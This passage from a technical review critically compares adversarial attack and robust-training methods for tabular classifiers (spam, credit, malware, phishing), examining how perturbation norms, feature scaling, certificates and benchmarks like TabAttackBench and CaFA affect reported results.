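| 0.7 | 91.1 / 89.6 | 90.6 / 90.7 | 90.5 / 89.1 |
| 1 | 90.5 / 87.3 | 89.9 / 92.0 | 89.8 / 92.5 |

Erdemir and colleagues write that unequal budgets win at every size, but at 0.7 the benign-class version is half a point behind.

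### Matching the methods on l2 size

To compare the methods, Erdemir and colleagues adjusted each ε until the training perturbations had about the same average l2 norm. On standardised features, the l2 norm treats a change of one standard deviation as equally large in every feature and ignores correlations between features, the assumption their method was meant to replace.

The average length also doesn't show how much the lengths vary. If half the training perturbations from the German Credit ellipse with a budget of 1.5 follow the correlation and half go against it, their l2 lengths are 1.90 and 0.95, with an average of 1.42. A network trained with equal budgets of 1.42 gets no perturbations longer than that, but half of those used to train a network on the ellipse are a third longer.

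Erdemir and colleagues also trained a third spam detector, called Combo, whose perturbations had to meet both the Mahalanobis limit and the ordinary l2 limit. With an average perturbation size of 0.3 in training and an l2 attack of size 0.5, the detector trained with equal budgets caught 30.5% of attacked spammers, Combo caught 47.9%, and the benign-class version caught 61.8%. Adding the l2 limit therefore removed nearly half the gain from unequal budgets. At the largest training size, 1.5, and an attack of size 0.7, the three scores were 89.8%, 91.8% and 93.5%. Unequal budgets still helped in both cases, even though the attack used an equal budget.

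We could instead compare the methods at settings that give up similar accuracy, which matters more to someone running a spam filter. On unaltered Twitter accounts, training with equal budgets at size 0.7 gives 91.1% accuracy, about the same as inverse correlation and the benign-class version at size 0.5. At these settings, equal budgets detect 89.6% of altered spammers, compared with 87.3% for inverse correlation and 86.8% for the benign-class version. Unequal budgets are better only if the operator accepts lower accuracy on unaltered accounts in return for detection above 90%. A fair comparison would plot accuracy against detection for each method, using more sizes than the five tested here.

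### Certificates for sets of different shapes

A test attack can miss a weakness, so researchers also try to find a certificate, a proof that no perturbation in a given set changes the model's answer. Erdemir and colleagues adapted a method that replaces each unit of the network with linear limits and calculates a lower bound on the margin between the right answer's score and the others. If the bound is above zero, the input is certified. The budget adds the term −ε‖Ω⁻¹ν‖q to the bound, where ν corresponds to the weights in the loan model and q is again the dual exponent.

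They applied this to 1,000 spammers with ε = 0.3. The table gives the percentage certified.

| Set of perturbations | Trained with equal budgets | Trained with benign-class Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | 34.7 | 43.0 |
| Inverse Shapley value | 72.6 | 74.7 |
| Inverse correlation | 76.8 | 78.4 |
| Mahalanobis, either version | 80.2 | 81.3 |

Comparing the two networks within a row is fair because both face the same set of perturbations. The benign-class training helps by 8.3 points against equal budgets and by about one point against the Mahalanobis set. Erdemir and colleagues also compare rows within a column, and conclude that unequal budgets give a tighter bound because the figure rises from 34.7% to 80.2%. The rise doesn't show this, because the rows use different sets and a tighter bound would have to be a more accurate answer about the same set.

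The sets may not have been the same size. In the preprint, Erdemir and colleagues state that they scaled each Ω to have the same norm as the identity matrix, but they don't name the norm. If they used the spectral norm, which is the most a matrix can stretch any vector, the ellipsoid would contain the whole ball. Every spammer safe in the ellipsoid would then also be safe in the ball, so the rate shouldn't have gone up.

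The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, is a more plausible choice. For the German Credit correlation and ε = 0.3, the unscaled ellipse has 20% less area than a disc of radius 0.3. Matching the Frobenius norms makes the ellipse 25% larger than the disc. The matched ellipse reaches 0.47 along the correlation and 0.24 against it. A network whose prediction flips only after a change of 0.25 against the correlation would therefore pass on the ellipse and fail on the disc, even though the ellipse is larger.

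In *ANCER*, Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) propose a stricter rule that one certificate is better than another only if its set contains the other's. For an ellipsoid and a ball, this means comparing the ellipsoid's shortest half-axis with the ball's radius. Here the shortest half-axis is 0.24 and the radius is 0.3, so the ellipse isn't better. They also compare volumes using a "proxy radius", the n-th root of the product of the n half-axes, which is 0.34 for the ellipse.

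On CIFAR-10, *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports a median certified volume 706 orders of magnitude larger than that of an optimistic version of *ANCER*. Taking the 3,072nd root, since there are 3,072 features, gives a factor of about 1.7 per feature, which is easier to interpret. Volume also includes perturbations in directions that no attacker would use.

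The importance-weighted rows are puzzling too. Allowing larger changes to the features a model relies on should make it easier to fool. In the loan model, an equal budget of 0.3 can raise the score by up to 0.40. If we weight the two features by the inverse of the model's weights and match the Frobenius norm, the score can rise by up to 0.59. Yet the certified rate for spammers more than doubled. Perhaps the network was most sensitive to features with low correlations and Shapley values, or perhaps the sets were smaller than the stated scaling implies. Publishing the half-axes would settle the question, but Erdemir and colleagues' released code covers only the malware experiments.

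They also certified the spam detectors with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common answer. If the noise has covariance Σ and the winning answer appears with probability p, the answer can't change for any perturbation with

√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. For p = 0.9, the limit is 1.28. Eiras and colleagues prove the same result by another route. (The conference version of the Erdemir paper has a different formula, which for 31 features would give a smaller limit of 0.93.) The rates were 51.0% with equal noise for the network trained on equal budgets, and 90.1% with benign-class noise for the benign-class network. That comparison changes the network and the set together. With equal noise for both, the benign-class network reached 61.8%.

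The model can also determine a certificate's shape. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) searches for the limits on each feature that give the largest certified volume around an input. These limits can help identify which features a model is sensitive to, but a spam filter's operator needs a certificate that covers the changes spammers can make.

### More room for important features, or less

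LowProFool multiplies each feature's change by its correlation with the outcome, while Erdemir and colleagues divide by it. The same statistic therefore produces opposite budgets. For the applicant in the LowProFool example, the smallest l2 attacks are:

| Weight on each change | Smallest attack |
|---|---|
| Correlation (LowProFool) | $2,000 and 6.4 years |
| None | $8,000 and 1.6 years |
| Inverse correlation (Erdemir and colleagues) | $9,846 and 0.1 years |

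LowProFool is designed to find false entries that an examiner would overlook, so it counts a change to a feature that predicts repayment as large. Erdemir and colleagues focus on which changes a model should learn to withstand. An attacker gains most by changing the features that affect the model's answer, so their training allows larger changes to those features. An examiner's attention matters less for malware than for loans because nobody inspects a program's byte counts by eye.

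This also explains why inverse correlation was among the best defences against LowProFool only at the larger sizes. Erdemir and colleagues had expected it to be the best, since both use correlations. But LowProFool puts most of its changes into features with low correlations, where their training allows the smallest changes.

Their approach also has a drawback, because a feature that predicts the label may be real evidence, and a network trained to ignore large changes in it loses some of that evidence. If malware needs a certain permission to work, the defender should want the network to rely on that permission, since an attacker can't remove it without breaking the malware. Correlation and Shapley values would both rate the permission as important and so give it a large budget.

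The mask avoids this and was also the most effective choice on Windows programs. A defender could first select the features an attacker can alter, then use correlations or costs to set their budgets. Erdemir and colleagues tested masks and Mahalanobis budgets only separately, so their results don't show how much the second step would add.

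## Eleven benchmark datasets: the same attacks under different measures

Erdemir and colleagues had to pick one measure, the l2 norm, to compare their training methods fairly, and the choice affected the comparison. TabAttackBench, a benchmark by He and colleagues, instead uses four measures to evaluate five attacks on four models and eleven datasets. Three of the datasets mix numbers and categories: Adult (incomes in US census records), Electricity (price changes) and COMPAS (criminal defendants' risk of reoffending). The other eight are purely numerical.

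He and colleagues first scaled every numerical feature to between 0 and 1 and one-hot encoded the categories. Three of the attacks limit the l∞ norm of the change: the gradient-sign attack, the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats it in small steps, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which does the same from a random starting point. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for a change with a small l2 norm. The models are logistic regression, an ordinary neural network, and two transformers designed for tables, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer.

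*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, by many of the same researchers, applies the same measures to five datasets and reports exact values for each attack.

### The four measures

- Sparsity is the number of changed features, ‖δ‖₀.
- Proximity is the ordinary size of the perturbation, ‖δ‖₂ or ‖δ‖∞.
- Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀ V⁻¹ δ).
- Sensitivity adds up the changes in numerical features, each divided by its standard deviation: |δ₁|/s₁ + |δ₂|/s₂ + …

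The benchmark reports deviation as an outlier rate, the share of altered records whose distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution and is meant for a record's distance from the centre of the data, but the printed formula uses the altered record's distance from the original. The two distances can give different results, because an unusual applicant's record may be an outlier before anyone alters it.

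The published sensitivities also don't match the formula. On the earlier study's Breast Cancer data, the gradient-sign attack changed nearly all 30 features by close to 0.3. If features are scaled from 0 to 1, no standard deviation can exceed 0.5, so the formula's sum should be at least 15. The table gives 1.99, which looks like an average over the features. Averaging doesn't affect rankings within a dataset. The value of 1.99 also suggests that the study scaled features by range, which it doesn't state, because the average couldn't exceed 0.3 with standardised features.

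The values in the two studies aren't directly comparable. For the gradient-sign attack on logistic regression with the Adult dataset, sensitivity is 2.49 in the earlier study and 0.13 in the benchmark, although both list a budget of 0.3.

### One model, three different winners and losers

The earlier study's results for logistic regression on German Credit show how much the measure matters. Perturbations with lower values are meant to be harder to notice.

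| Measure | Gradient-sign | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features changed | 4.31 | 5.01 | 4.65 |
| l2 | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.644 |
| l∞ | 0.300 | 0.415 | 0.336 |
| Deviation | 0.152 | 0.154 | 0.211 |
| Sensitivity | 1.117 | 1.067 | 0.977 |

The gradient-sign attack ranks first under four measures and last under sensitivity. DeepFool ranks last under l2 and first under sensitivity, so the three attacks rank in opposite orders under those two measures.

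We can't attribute the reversal between the l2 and sensitivity rows to the norm alone. Sensitivity sums absolute changes instead of squares, but it also divides them by the standard deviation and leaves out categorical features. To isolate the effect of p, a comparison would have to keep the scale and the set of features the same.

An attack that moves every feature by a fixed share of its range has a high sensitivity wherever a few records stretch the range. In the loan example with a top income of $200,000, a change of 0.3 of the range is $60,000, or two standard deviations. If one richer applicant raises the top income to $500,000, the standard deviation grows only to about $32,900, but 0.3 of the range becomes $150,000, or about 4.6 standard deviations.

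Ranking attacks by deviation can also reverse their order, because a perturbation with a small l2 size can still break the correlations between features. On Electricity with logistic regression, DeepFool's perturbations had an average l2 size of 0.10 in the benchmark, and Carlini–Wagner's 0.17. But DeepFool turned at least 12% of records into outliers on every model, while Carlini–Wagner turned at most 9%.

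### What an attack minimises, and when it stops

He et al. conclude that l2 attacks stay closer to the original record than l∞ attacks, and attribute this to what each attack optimises. Different stopping rules are also part of the explanation. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are designed to stop near the point where the model's prediction changes, while the gradient-sign attack uses its whole budget even if a tenth would have been enough.

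We can separate the two effects in the loan model, with features scaled by range and a top income of $200,000. Each of the first two attacks is the smallest possible under its own norm. The third moves both features by 0.3.

| Attack | l2 | l∞ | Sensitivity (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest l2 | 0.047 | 0.044 | 0.37 |
| Smallest l∞ | 0.051 | 0.036 | 0.42 |
| Fixed l∞ budget of 0.3 | 0.424 | 0.300 | 3.50 |

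Each of the first two attacks produces the smaller perturbation by its own measure, but the two differ by less than a quarter on any measure. The fixed budget makes the perturbation about eight times as large on all three measures. In this example, the stopping rule affects the perturbation's size far more than the norm does.

On real data too, an attack that minimises l2 can beat an l∞ attack by the l∞ measure. On the Diabetes dataset with logistic regression, the gradient-sign and Carlini–Wagner attacks both succeeded 75.0% of the time, but the average l∞ size was 0.300 for the gradient-sign attack and 0.149 for Carlini–Wagner, which minimises l2. A search for the smallest l∞ perturbation could never do worse by that measure than Carlini–Wagner on a record that both attacks flip. To isolate the effect of the norm, a benchmark would need to run a smallest-change search under each norm and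 then apply every measure to all the results.

An attack with a small average perturbation can also make a change that a doctor would notice. Carlini–Wagner had the lowest average l2 on that Diabetes model, 0.19, but one of its successful attacks raised a patient's body mass index from 30.2 to 43.2, which is severe obesity.

### Success rates and failed attacks

These are the earlier study's success rates for logistic regression, next to the model's ordinary accuracy, all in per cent:

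| Dataset | Model accuracy | Gradient-sign | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.3 | 85.0 | 69.9 | 82.7 |
| COMPAS | 79.6 | 79.3 | 69.5 | 79.3 |
| German Credit | 80.5 | 80.7 | 72.4 | 81.3 |
| Diabetes | 76.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 78.1 |
| Breast Cancer | 98.3 | 96.9 | 90.6 | 98.4 |

The best success rates almost equal the models' original accuracy because the study counts every altered record whose prediction differs from the true label as a success. With two classes, an attack that flips every prediction makes the right answers wrong and the wrong answers right, so its success rate equals the original accuracy. The attacks flipped nearly every prediction on both the Breast Cancer and Diabetes models, so the Breast Cancer model isn't easier to fool.

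Under this definition, even an attack that changes nothing gets a score above zero if the classifier already makes errors. On Adult, a linear support vector classifier gets 14.7% of unaltered records wrong, and Carlini–Wagner has a success rate of 14.8% against it, with an average l2 perturbation size of 0.0006. The study sensibly leaves this combination out of its rankings because its success rate is below the 30% cut-off.

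Even for attacks above the cut-off, failed attempts still affect the averages. On Adult, Carlini–Wagner has by far the smallest average l2 size against the neural network, at 0.187 compared with 0.566 for the gradient-sign attack. But it succeeded on only 45% of records, and the study found that its successful perturbations tended to be larger than its failed ones. In the benchmark, He and colleagues praise the attack's l2 size of zero against logistic regression on the phoneme dataset (speech sounds), but it changed 0% of the features there, so it hadn't perturbed the records at all. Comparing sizes only on records that every attack flipped would avoid this problem.

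The benchmark reports success rates mostly as curves over budgets from 0.01 to 1. The l∞ attacks did better than the l2 attacks on Adult and COMPAS. On Electricity, nearly every attack worked, and even Carlini–Wagner came close to 100% on three of the four models. Attacks needed larger budgets against the two transformers than against the other two models, particularly on Adult.

Against FT-Transformer on the breast cancer data, BIM's success rate fell from about 35% to almost zero as the budget grew. A larger norm ball contains every smaller one, so the best possible attack can't get weaker, and the drop must have come from BIM's search. When He and colleagues cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20, the drop disappeared.

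### What it costs to change a category

Switching from one category to another changes two one-hot columns by 1 each, so the change has size 2 under l1, 1.41 under l2 (as in the marital status example) and 1 under l∞, however similar the categories are. Changing "divorced" to "separated" is as large a change as "never married" to "widowed". Under l1, any switch is as large as moving two range-scaled numeric features across their full ranges.

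Standardising the columns makes the measured size of a category change depend on how common the categories are. If a share q of records belongs to a category, its column has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)). That is 0.5 for a category containing half the records and about 0.1 for one containing 1%, so a change of 1 in the column counts as 2 standard deviations in the first case and about 10 in the second.

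| Categories switched | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two, columns not standardised | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Held by 50% and 50% | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Held by 50% and 1% | 12.1 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| Held by 1% and 1% | 20.1 | 14.2 | 10.1 |

Rarity may be a fair measure of how odd a record looks, but it is a poor measure of effort, because ticking a rare box on a form takes no longer than ticking a common one.

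Numbering the categories 1, 2, 3 isn't a good alternative, because it imposes an order and makes category 1 closer to 2 than to 3. He et al. suggest Gower's distance, which is designed for mixed data. In its usual form, it averages the range-scaled changes in numbers and counts each changed category as 1. This gives a switch half the weight it has under l1, but any switch still counts as much as moving income from the lowest value in the data to the highest. Someone who knows the domain would have to specify that "divorced" and "separated" are closer than other pairs.

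### Attacks that move a category part of the way

Gradient attacks treat one-hot columns as ordinary numbers, so they can turn (0, 1, 0) into (0.3, 0.7, 0.3). Rounding that to the nearest valid category gives back the original. Under an l∞ limit of ε, the original category's column can fall only to 1 − ε and the others can rise only to ε, so no category can switch unless ε is at least 0.5.

This explains why, in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, the gradient-sign attack and PGD did not change race, sex or marital status in any of 6,513 Adult records with a budget of 0.3. DeepFool, which has no such cap, changed race in 648 of them, sex in 345 and marital status in 1,096 when it attacked the neural network. The l∞ attacks left these immutable features unchanged only because the budget happened to be too small. A budget of 0.6 would have allowed all three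 changes.

Category switches probably also explain why DeepFool did badly on that network in l2, the measure it tries to minimise. Its average l2 size was 0.963, compared with 0.566 for the gradient-sign attack, which doesn't minimise l2. Attacks can also produce contradictory records. One COMPAS attack on logistic regression changed a man's age from 80 to 18, his prior offences from 0 to 38 and his race from Caucasian to Native American, but left him in the "greater than 45" age group.

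TabAttackBench counts how many encoded columns change, rather than how many categories switch. By this count, PGD changed about half the categorical columns on every model, whereas the gradient-sign attack and BIM changed almost none on the neural networks. He et al. suggest that PGD's projection helps it move between discrete categories.

PGD's random start is a simpler explanation. It adds noise between −ε and ε to every column. If PGD then clips the columns to the range from 0 to 1, it removes negative noise from columns at 0 and positive noise from columns at 1, so about half of those columns end up unchanged. BIM has no random start and doesn't change the categories.

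The l2 sizes support this. If half of the m one-hot columns keep their noise, the noise alone has an l2 length of about ε√(m/6). The table compares this length with the benchmark's figures for PGD, using the budget that He and colleagues list as best for each model.

| Dataset and model | One-hot columns | Budget | Noise alone | Reported l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, neural network | 99 | 1 | 4.06 | 4.42 |
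| Adult, FT-Transformer | 99 | 0.5 | 2.03 | 2.25 |
| COMPAS, FT-Transformer | 50 | 1 | 2.89 | 3.14 |

Noise in the categories accounts for nearly all of the distance. He et al. interpret these large distances as a sign that PGD sacrifices closeness for effectiveness.

The table also conflicts with He and colleagues' statement that they compared sizes at a standard budget of 0.3 for all three l∞ attacks. Adult has 105 columns after encoding, so a perturbation that changes each by at most 0.3 has an l2 size of at most 0.3 × √105 = 3.07. The reported 4.42 must come from a larger budget, which is consistent with the individually chosen budgets. Those budgets also fit the results on house_16H, a housing dataset, where the l∞ attacks have l2 sizes of 0.91 to 0.95 on two models and 0.29 to 0.36 on the other two. He and colleagues attribute the gap to model architecture, but the budgets they chose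 were 0.3 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second.

### Outlier rates and a combined score

The outlier rates separate the attacks more clearly than the other measures do. Each cell gives the percentage of altered records counted as outliers, across the four models:

| Dataset | l∞ attacks | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | about 100 | 14–34 | 20–46 |
| COMPAS | 100 | 6–9 | 22–51 |
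| Electricity | 60–88 | 2–9 | 12–39 |
| house_16H | about 100 | 36–65 | 38–74 |
| jm1 (software defects) | 100 | 16–78 | 52–83 |

On the breast cancer data, even the two l2 attacks produced outliers 67% to 93% of the time. Comparing this with the outlier rate for unaltered records would show how much of it the attacks caused. The fixed budgets also inflate the first column, for the same reason as with the loan model.

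He and colleagues combine the four measures into one imperceptibility score, where lower is better, and find that DeepFool best balances subtlety and success. They use a harmonic mean so that a weakness in any one measure will show. But a harmonic mean is pulled down strongly by low values, which are good here, so one good value can hide three bad ones. If an attack scores 1 on three measures and 0.01 on the fourth, the harmonic mean is 0.04, far below 0.181, their upper limit for an imperceptible attack. Such an attack could change every feature and turn every record into an outlier. An ordinary average, or the worst of the four values, would do what they intended.

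### Measuring distance in a learned space

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* tries to avoid both the one-hot problem and the outliers by measuring changes somewhere else. A neural network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each record into a latent vector of 8 or 16 numbers and to rebuild the record from it. The attack adds δ to the latent vector and minimises

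λ · (the model's remaining preference for the correct answer) + ‖δ‖₂²

The rebuilt record is the adversarial example. Its categories are always valid because the network outputs one for each feature, and changing a category no longer counts as a fixed distance of 1.41.

To score the attacks, the paper multiplies the success rate by the share of altered records that are not outliers. It calls the result the in-distribution success rate. Here are the percentages for an ordinary neural network:

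| Dataset | Gradient-sign: success / outliers / in-distribution | Latent attack: success / outliers / in-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8 / 78.2 / 20.8 | 51.0 / 16.5 / 42.6 |
| Phishing | 94.6 / 100 / 0.0 | 98.0 / 17.8 / 80.6 |
| Covertype | 92.4 / 100 / 0.0 | 88.7 / 36.1 / 56.7 |
| Electricity | 59.6 / 0.0 / 59.6 | 80.2 / 3.0 / 77.8 |
| Pendigits | 77.0 / 0.0 / 77.0 | 90.8 / 5.5 / 85.8 |
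| German Credit | 98.7 / 78.0 / 21.7 | 9.4 / 0.0 / 9.4 |

The latent attack does better on five of the six datasets. On German Credit it hardly works, while ordinary PGD reaches an in-distribution rate of 70.4%. With only 1,000 records to learn from, the autoencoder reconstructs just 74% of the categories correctly.

The comparison favours the latent attack, because the paper identifies outliers by their Mahalanobis distance in the same latent space where that attack keeps its changes small. As with LowProFool, an attack should score best on the measure it limits. The cut-off for outliers may also be too high, because the paper's formula compares the distance itself with a chi-squared value meant for the squared distance. With 16 latent numbers, the cut-off is 26.3 instead of 5.1. If the code follows the formula, many outliers went uncounted.

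The stopping rule matters in the latent space too, so moving an attack there isn't enough by itself to avoid outliers. PGD with a fixed budget in that space turned 79.4% of the Adult records and 77.4% of the Phishing records into outliers, compared with 16.5% and 17.8% for the attack that penalises the perturbation's size.

A more basic objection is that this method moves the choice of scale into the learned model, where it is harder to see. The autoencoder's training loss adds squared errors in the standardised numbers to a separate penalty for wrong categories, which sets how large an error in income counts as much as a wrong marital status. The weight on another term, which keeps the latent numbers close to a standard normal distribution, varies from 0.0001 to 0.01 between datasets. Retraining with different weights changes the distance, and a loan officer can't check or dispute a latent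 unit the way they could "$30,000 counts as one unit".

Latent distance also misses some changes, because rebuilding a record can alter it even when δ is zero. German Credit has 11 categorical features in this study, and the autoencoder gets 26% of categories wrong. If those errors fell independently, about 96% of records would come back with at least one changed category at a latent distance of zero. On Adult, where the autoencoder gets 1.4% of categories wrong, about a tenth of records would.

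### What published studies do

Most researchers still use measures inherited from work on images. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and found that 34 used an lp norm as an attack objective. They also report that 13 of the 19 gradient-based attacks adapt an attack designed for images. Twelve studies gave lp sizes for their results, but none discussed what those sizes meant for how plausible the records looked.

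Limits on individual features are about as common as lp norms. Of the 53 studies, 38 kept values within valid types and ranges, 33 protected immutable features, and 28 preserved relationships between features, such as a total that must equal the sum of its parts. Only 13 did all three. Just six considered whether the original label was still correct for the altered record.

Studies that use the same norm may still measure different things. Six papers on tabular attacks listed by He and colleagues handle categorical features in four ways: one drops them, one numbers them, two use one-hot encoding, and two divide the continuous features into categories instead. An l2 size of 0.5 means something different in each. Converting a result to another encoding or scale usually requires running the attack again, but Dyrmishi and colleagues found public code for only 21 of the 61 attacks they reviewed.

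## Phishing pages: limiting both how many features change and how far

Mathov and colleagues count changed features because differences in feature scale distort l1, l2 and l∞. In their Home Credit data, the smallest and largest values are about a billion apart, so a norm that adds or compares raw changes mostly reflects whichever feature has the largest values. They also argue that someone who has to alter real facts, such as a salary, would rather alter few of them. Their attack changed an average of 2.27 of 52 features in Home Credit, 3.51 of 126 in intensive care records and 5.28 of 157 in Airbnb listings.

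But a count of changed features doesn't measure how drastic each change is. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". This change has an l0 size of 1, but the applicant is now a worse risk and the bank would be right to reject them.

Mathov and colleagues' attack seems to have made some drastic changes. They report the l1 size of the changes to numerical features, and dividing it by the number of numerical features changed gives an average change of 10.0 units in Home Credit, 3.0 in the intensive care data and 4.5 in the Airbnb data. Range-scaled changes can't exceed 1, so the units are probably standard deviations. In the loan model, ten standard deviations of income would be $300,000.

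### Capping the distance, then cutting the number of changes

*CaFA*, the attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues that came up with the loan model, first limits how far each ordered feature can move, then looks for a perturbation that changes fewer features. (An ordered feature is any number, whole or fractional, as opposed to a category.) If Rᵢ is the range of feature i, the limit is

max over ordered features of |δᵢ| / Rᵢ ≤ ε

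This is the l∞ norm with range scaling, although Ben-Tov and colleagues call it "standardized". They set ε to 1/30 for every feature in all their main experiments.

The steps use the same scale. Ordinary PGD moves every feature by the same number of units. Their version, TabPGD, moves every ordered feature by the same share of its range:

x ← x + α · R ⊙ sign(∇ₓL)

With α = ε/100, each step changes a feature by 1/3,000 of its range. In the loan model with a top income of $200,000, that is $67 of income and 0.02 years of age. An unscaled step of size 1 would change income by one dollar and age by one year.

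For categorical features, TabPGD adds up the slopes for each one-hot column over all the steps so far and switches to the category with the largest total, so the record always has exactly one valid category. A switch adds nothing to the range-scaled size, which avoids the fixed one-hot distance that *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* criticises. But it also means the 1/30 limit doesn't answer the objection about employment status, because a change of status still has an l0 size of 1 and a range-scaled size of zero.

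To reduce the count, CaFA runs TabPGD repeatedly. After each run it freezes the feature that seems to have contributed least, and it stops when the attack no longer improves or after 30 rounds. The score for each feature is

pᵢ = gᵢδᵢ / Rᵢ

where g is the gradient of the loss. For a category, the attack adds up the scores of its one-hot columns.

This formula's division by each feature's range is correct only if g is the slope per full range, which the paper doesn't specify. If g is the slope per raw unit, such as a dollar, then multiplying it by the change in dollars already gives the feature's effect on the score. In the loan model, the smallest range-scaled l∞ attack raises income by $7,273 and age by 2.2 years, which add 0.29 and 0.11 to the score, so we should freeze age first. If we also divided these effects by the ranges of $200,000 and 60 years, income would have the lower result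 and we would freeze it instead.

### What a thirtieth of the range allows

Adult, one of the three test datasets, comes from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Adult*, 1996). The ranges below are from a copy of the data, Hugging Face's *uci adult income*.

| Feature | Range | A thirtieth of the range |
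|---|---|---|
| Age | 17 to 90 | 2.4 years |
| Hours worked per week | 1 to 99 | 3.3 hours |
| Education level | 1 to 16 | 0.5 levels |
| Capital gains | $0 to about $100,000 | about $3,300 |
| Capital losses | $0 to about $4,360 | about $145 |
| Census sampling weight | 12,300 to 1.48 million | about 49,000 |

Ben-Tov and colleagues treat all six features as whole numbers. Age can therefore change by two years, but education can't change at all, because a limit of 1/30 on 16 levels allows a change of only half a level. This restriction on education is a side effect of the limit rather than a deliberate choice.

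The limit on capital gains has the opposite problem. In the dataset, 91.7% of people have no capital gains (YData, 2024), so a gain of $3,300 would put most people in a group that contains fewer than one in ten. A change of 2.4 years in age is the same share of the feature's range, but it is small compared with the 20 years spanned by the middle half of ages.

A few very large gains set this range, as one rich applicant did in the loan model, but the other usual scales don't solve the problem. The median absolute deviation is zero, so we can't divide by it. With percentiles, a gain of one dollar would move someone past most of the population. Someone has to decide how much the first dollar of capital gains should count, and that depends on whether anyone checks the gains.

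One TabPGD step changes age by 0.024 years, and the paper describes rounding to the closest whole number after each step. Taken literally, this rounding would cancel every step and leave age at its random starting value.

### Rules that link features

Even small changes can produce an impossible record. For example, if all the links on a web page are empty, 20% of them can't also lead to other sites. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' review, 19 studies explicitly enforce rules between features. Fourteen use rules written by hand, and five use rules extracted from data.

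Ben-Tov and colleagues extract their rules using denial constraints, an idea from database research. Each constraint lists conditions that can't all hold for a pair of records. They accept constraints that up to 1% of the training data violates, then rank them and keep about 5,000 for each dataset. After the attack, a solver changes up to half of the features to make the record satisfy the rules, while keeping ordered features within the 1/30 limit.

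Ben-Tov and colleagues judged each set of rules by two rates. Completeness is the share of real test records that satisfy every rule, which was 95.4% for the phishing data, 88.3% for a bank marketing dataset and 84.7% for Adult. Soundness is the share of deliberately broken records that the rules catch. To measure it on the bank data, they altered records to break known rules, such as one that students are single and no older than 35. The mined rules caught 75.1% of the altered records. Rules mined with an older method, used by Sheatsley and colleagues, accepted 99.1% of real bank records but caught only 7.9% of broken ones.

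The choice of rules greatly affects how successful an attack appears. On the bank data, about 78% of CaFA's altered records both fooled the network and satisfied a weak set of rules, but about 30% did so with the strongest set.

### Range-scaled and unscaled attacks

The phishing dataset has 10,000 web pages, half of them phishing, and the models used 10 of its 48 features. The bank dataset has 45,000 clients and 11 features, and the task is to predict which clients will buy a service. Adult has about 32,500 people and 13 features.

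Each cell in the table gives the percentage of altered records that both fooled an ordinary neural network and satisfied the mined rules. The second number, where there is one, is the average number of features changed in those records.

| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled PGD | 0.3 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Unscaled PGD, then solver | 2.3 | 14.1 | 8.5 |
| TabPGD | 19.3 / 5.5 | 9.9 / 6.2 | 16.3 / 4.4 |
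| TabPGD with fewer changes | 47.4 / 2.1 | 16.0 / 2.9 | 20.4 / 2.3 |
| TabPGD, then solver | 67.0 / 5.5 | 28.4 / 6.7 | 32.5 / 5.1 |
| TabPGD with fewer changes, then solver | 58.5 / 3.1 | 27.3 / 4.1 | 32.4 / 3.2 |

Without the solver, unscaled PGD fooled the network every time, but almost all of its records broke the rules. Its settings help explain why. Ben-Tov and colleagues gave it a budget of 100 and a step of 1 for every feature. If those are in the features' original units, no single number could suit every feature. The budget would not limit age, which has a range of 73 years, but it would let capital gains change by only $100, far less than CaFA allows. A single step would cover the whole range of a feature that runs from 0 to 1, such as a share of links.

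The table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from scaling, because TabPGD also keeps categories valid, rounds whole numbers and uses a much smaller budget for most features. To isolate the effect of scaling, an experiment would have to make the same changes to unscaled PGD. The gap also depends on the rules. Under the older, weaker rules, unscaled PGD with the solver reached 67.1% on the phishing data, compared with 82.5% for TabPGD.

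Ben-Tov and colleagues say in their summary that CaFA changes 15–30% of the features on average. In their detailed results for this network, the share is 18–26% before the solver runs and 25–37% afterwards, because the solver changes some features itself.

The average range-scaled sizes are small, but they leave out changes to categorical features. On the phishing data, the attack with fewer changes had an average size of 0.0005 before the solver ran, compared with a limit of 0.033. Since this attack changed about two features per page, most of its changes were probably to categorical features.

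Both limits matter because an attack can do better on one measure and worse on the other. On the phishing data, MoEvA2, a genetic search by other researchers, changed 2.0 features on average when given the mined rules, about one fewer than the full CaFA attack. But its changes had an average range-scaled size of 0.20, ten times CaFA's 0.02.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that MoEvA2 produced more successful, rule-abiding records when it minimised l2 than when it minimised l∞, even though they measured the size of its changes with a version of l∞. This may be because l∞ falls only when the search reduces the largest change, while l2 falls when it reduces any of them.

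### Changing the limit

The 1/30 limit doesn't apply to categories, so tightening it may not make an attack much weaker. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ran CaFA on Adult, the bank data and a different phishing dataset, with limits of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.075. The table shows their neural network's accuracy, in per cent, after the attack and the solver were run.

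| Limit | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.8 | 87.8 | 84.3 |
| 0.01 | 42.0 | 84.3 | 64.2 |
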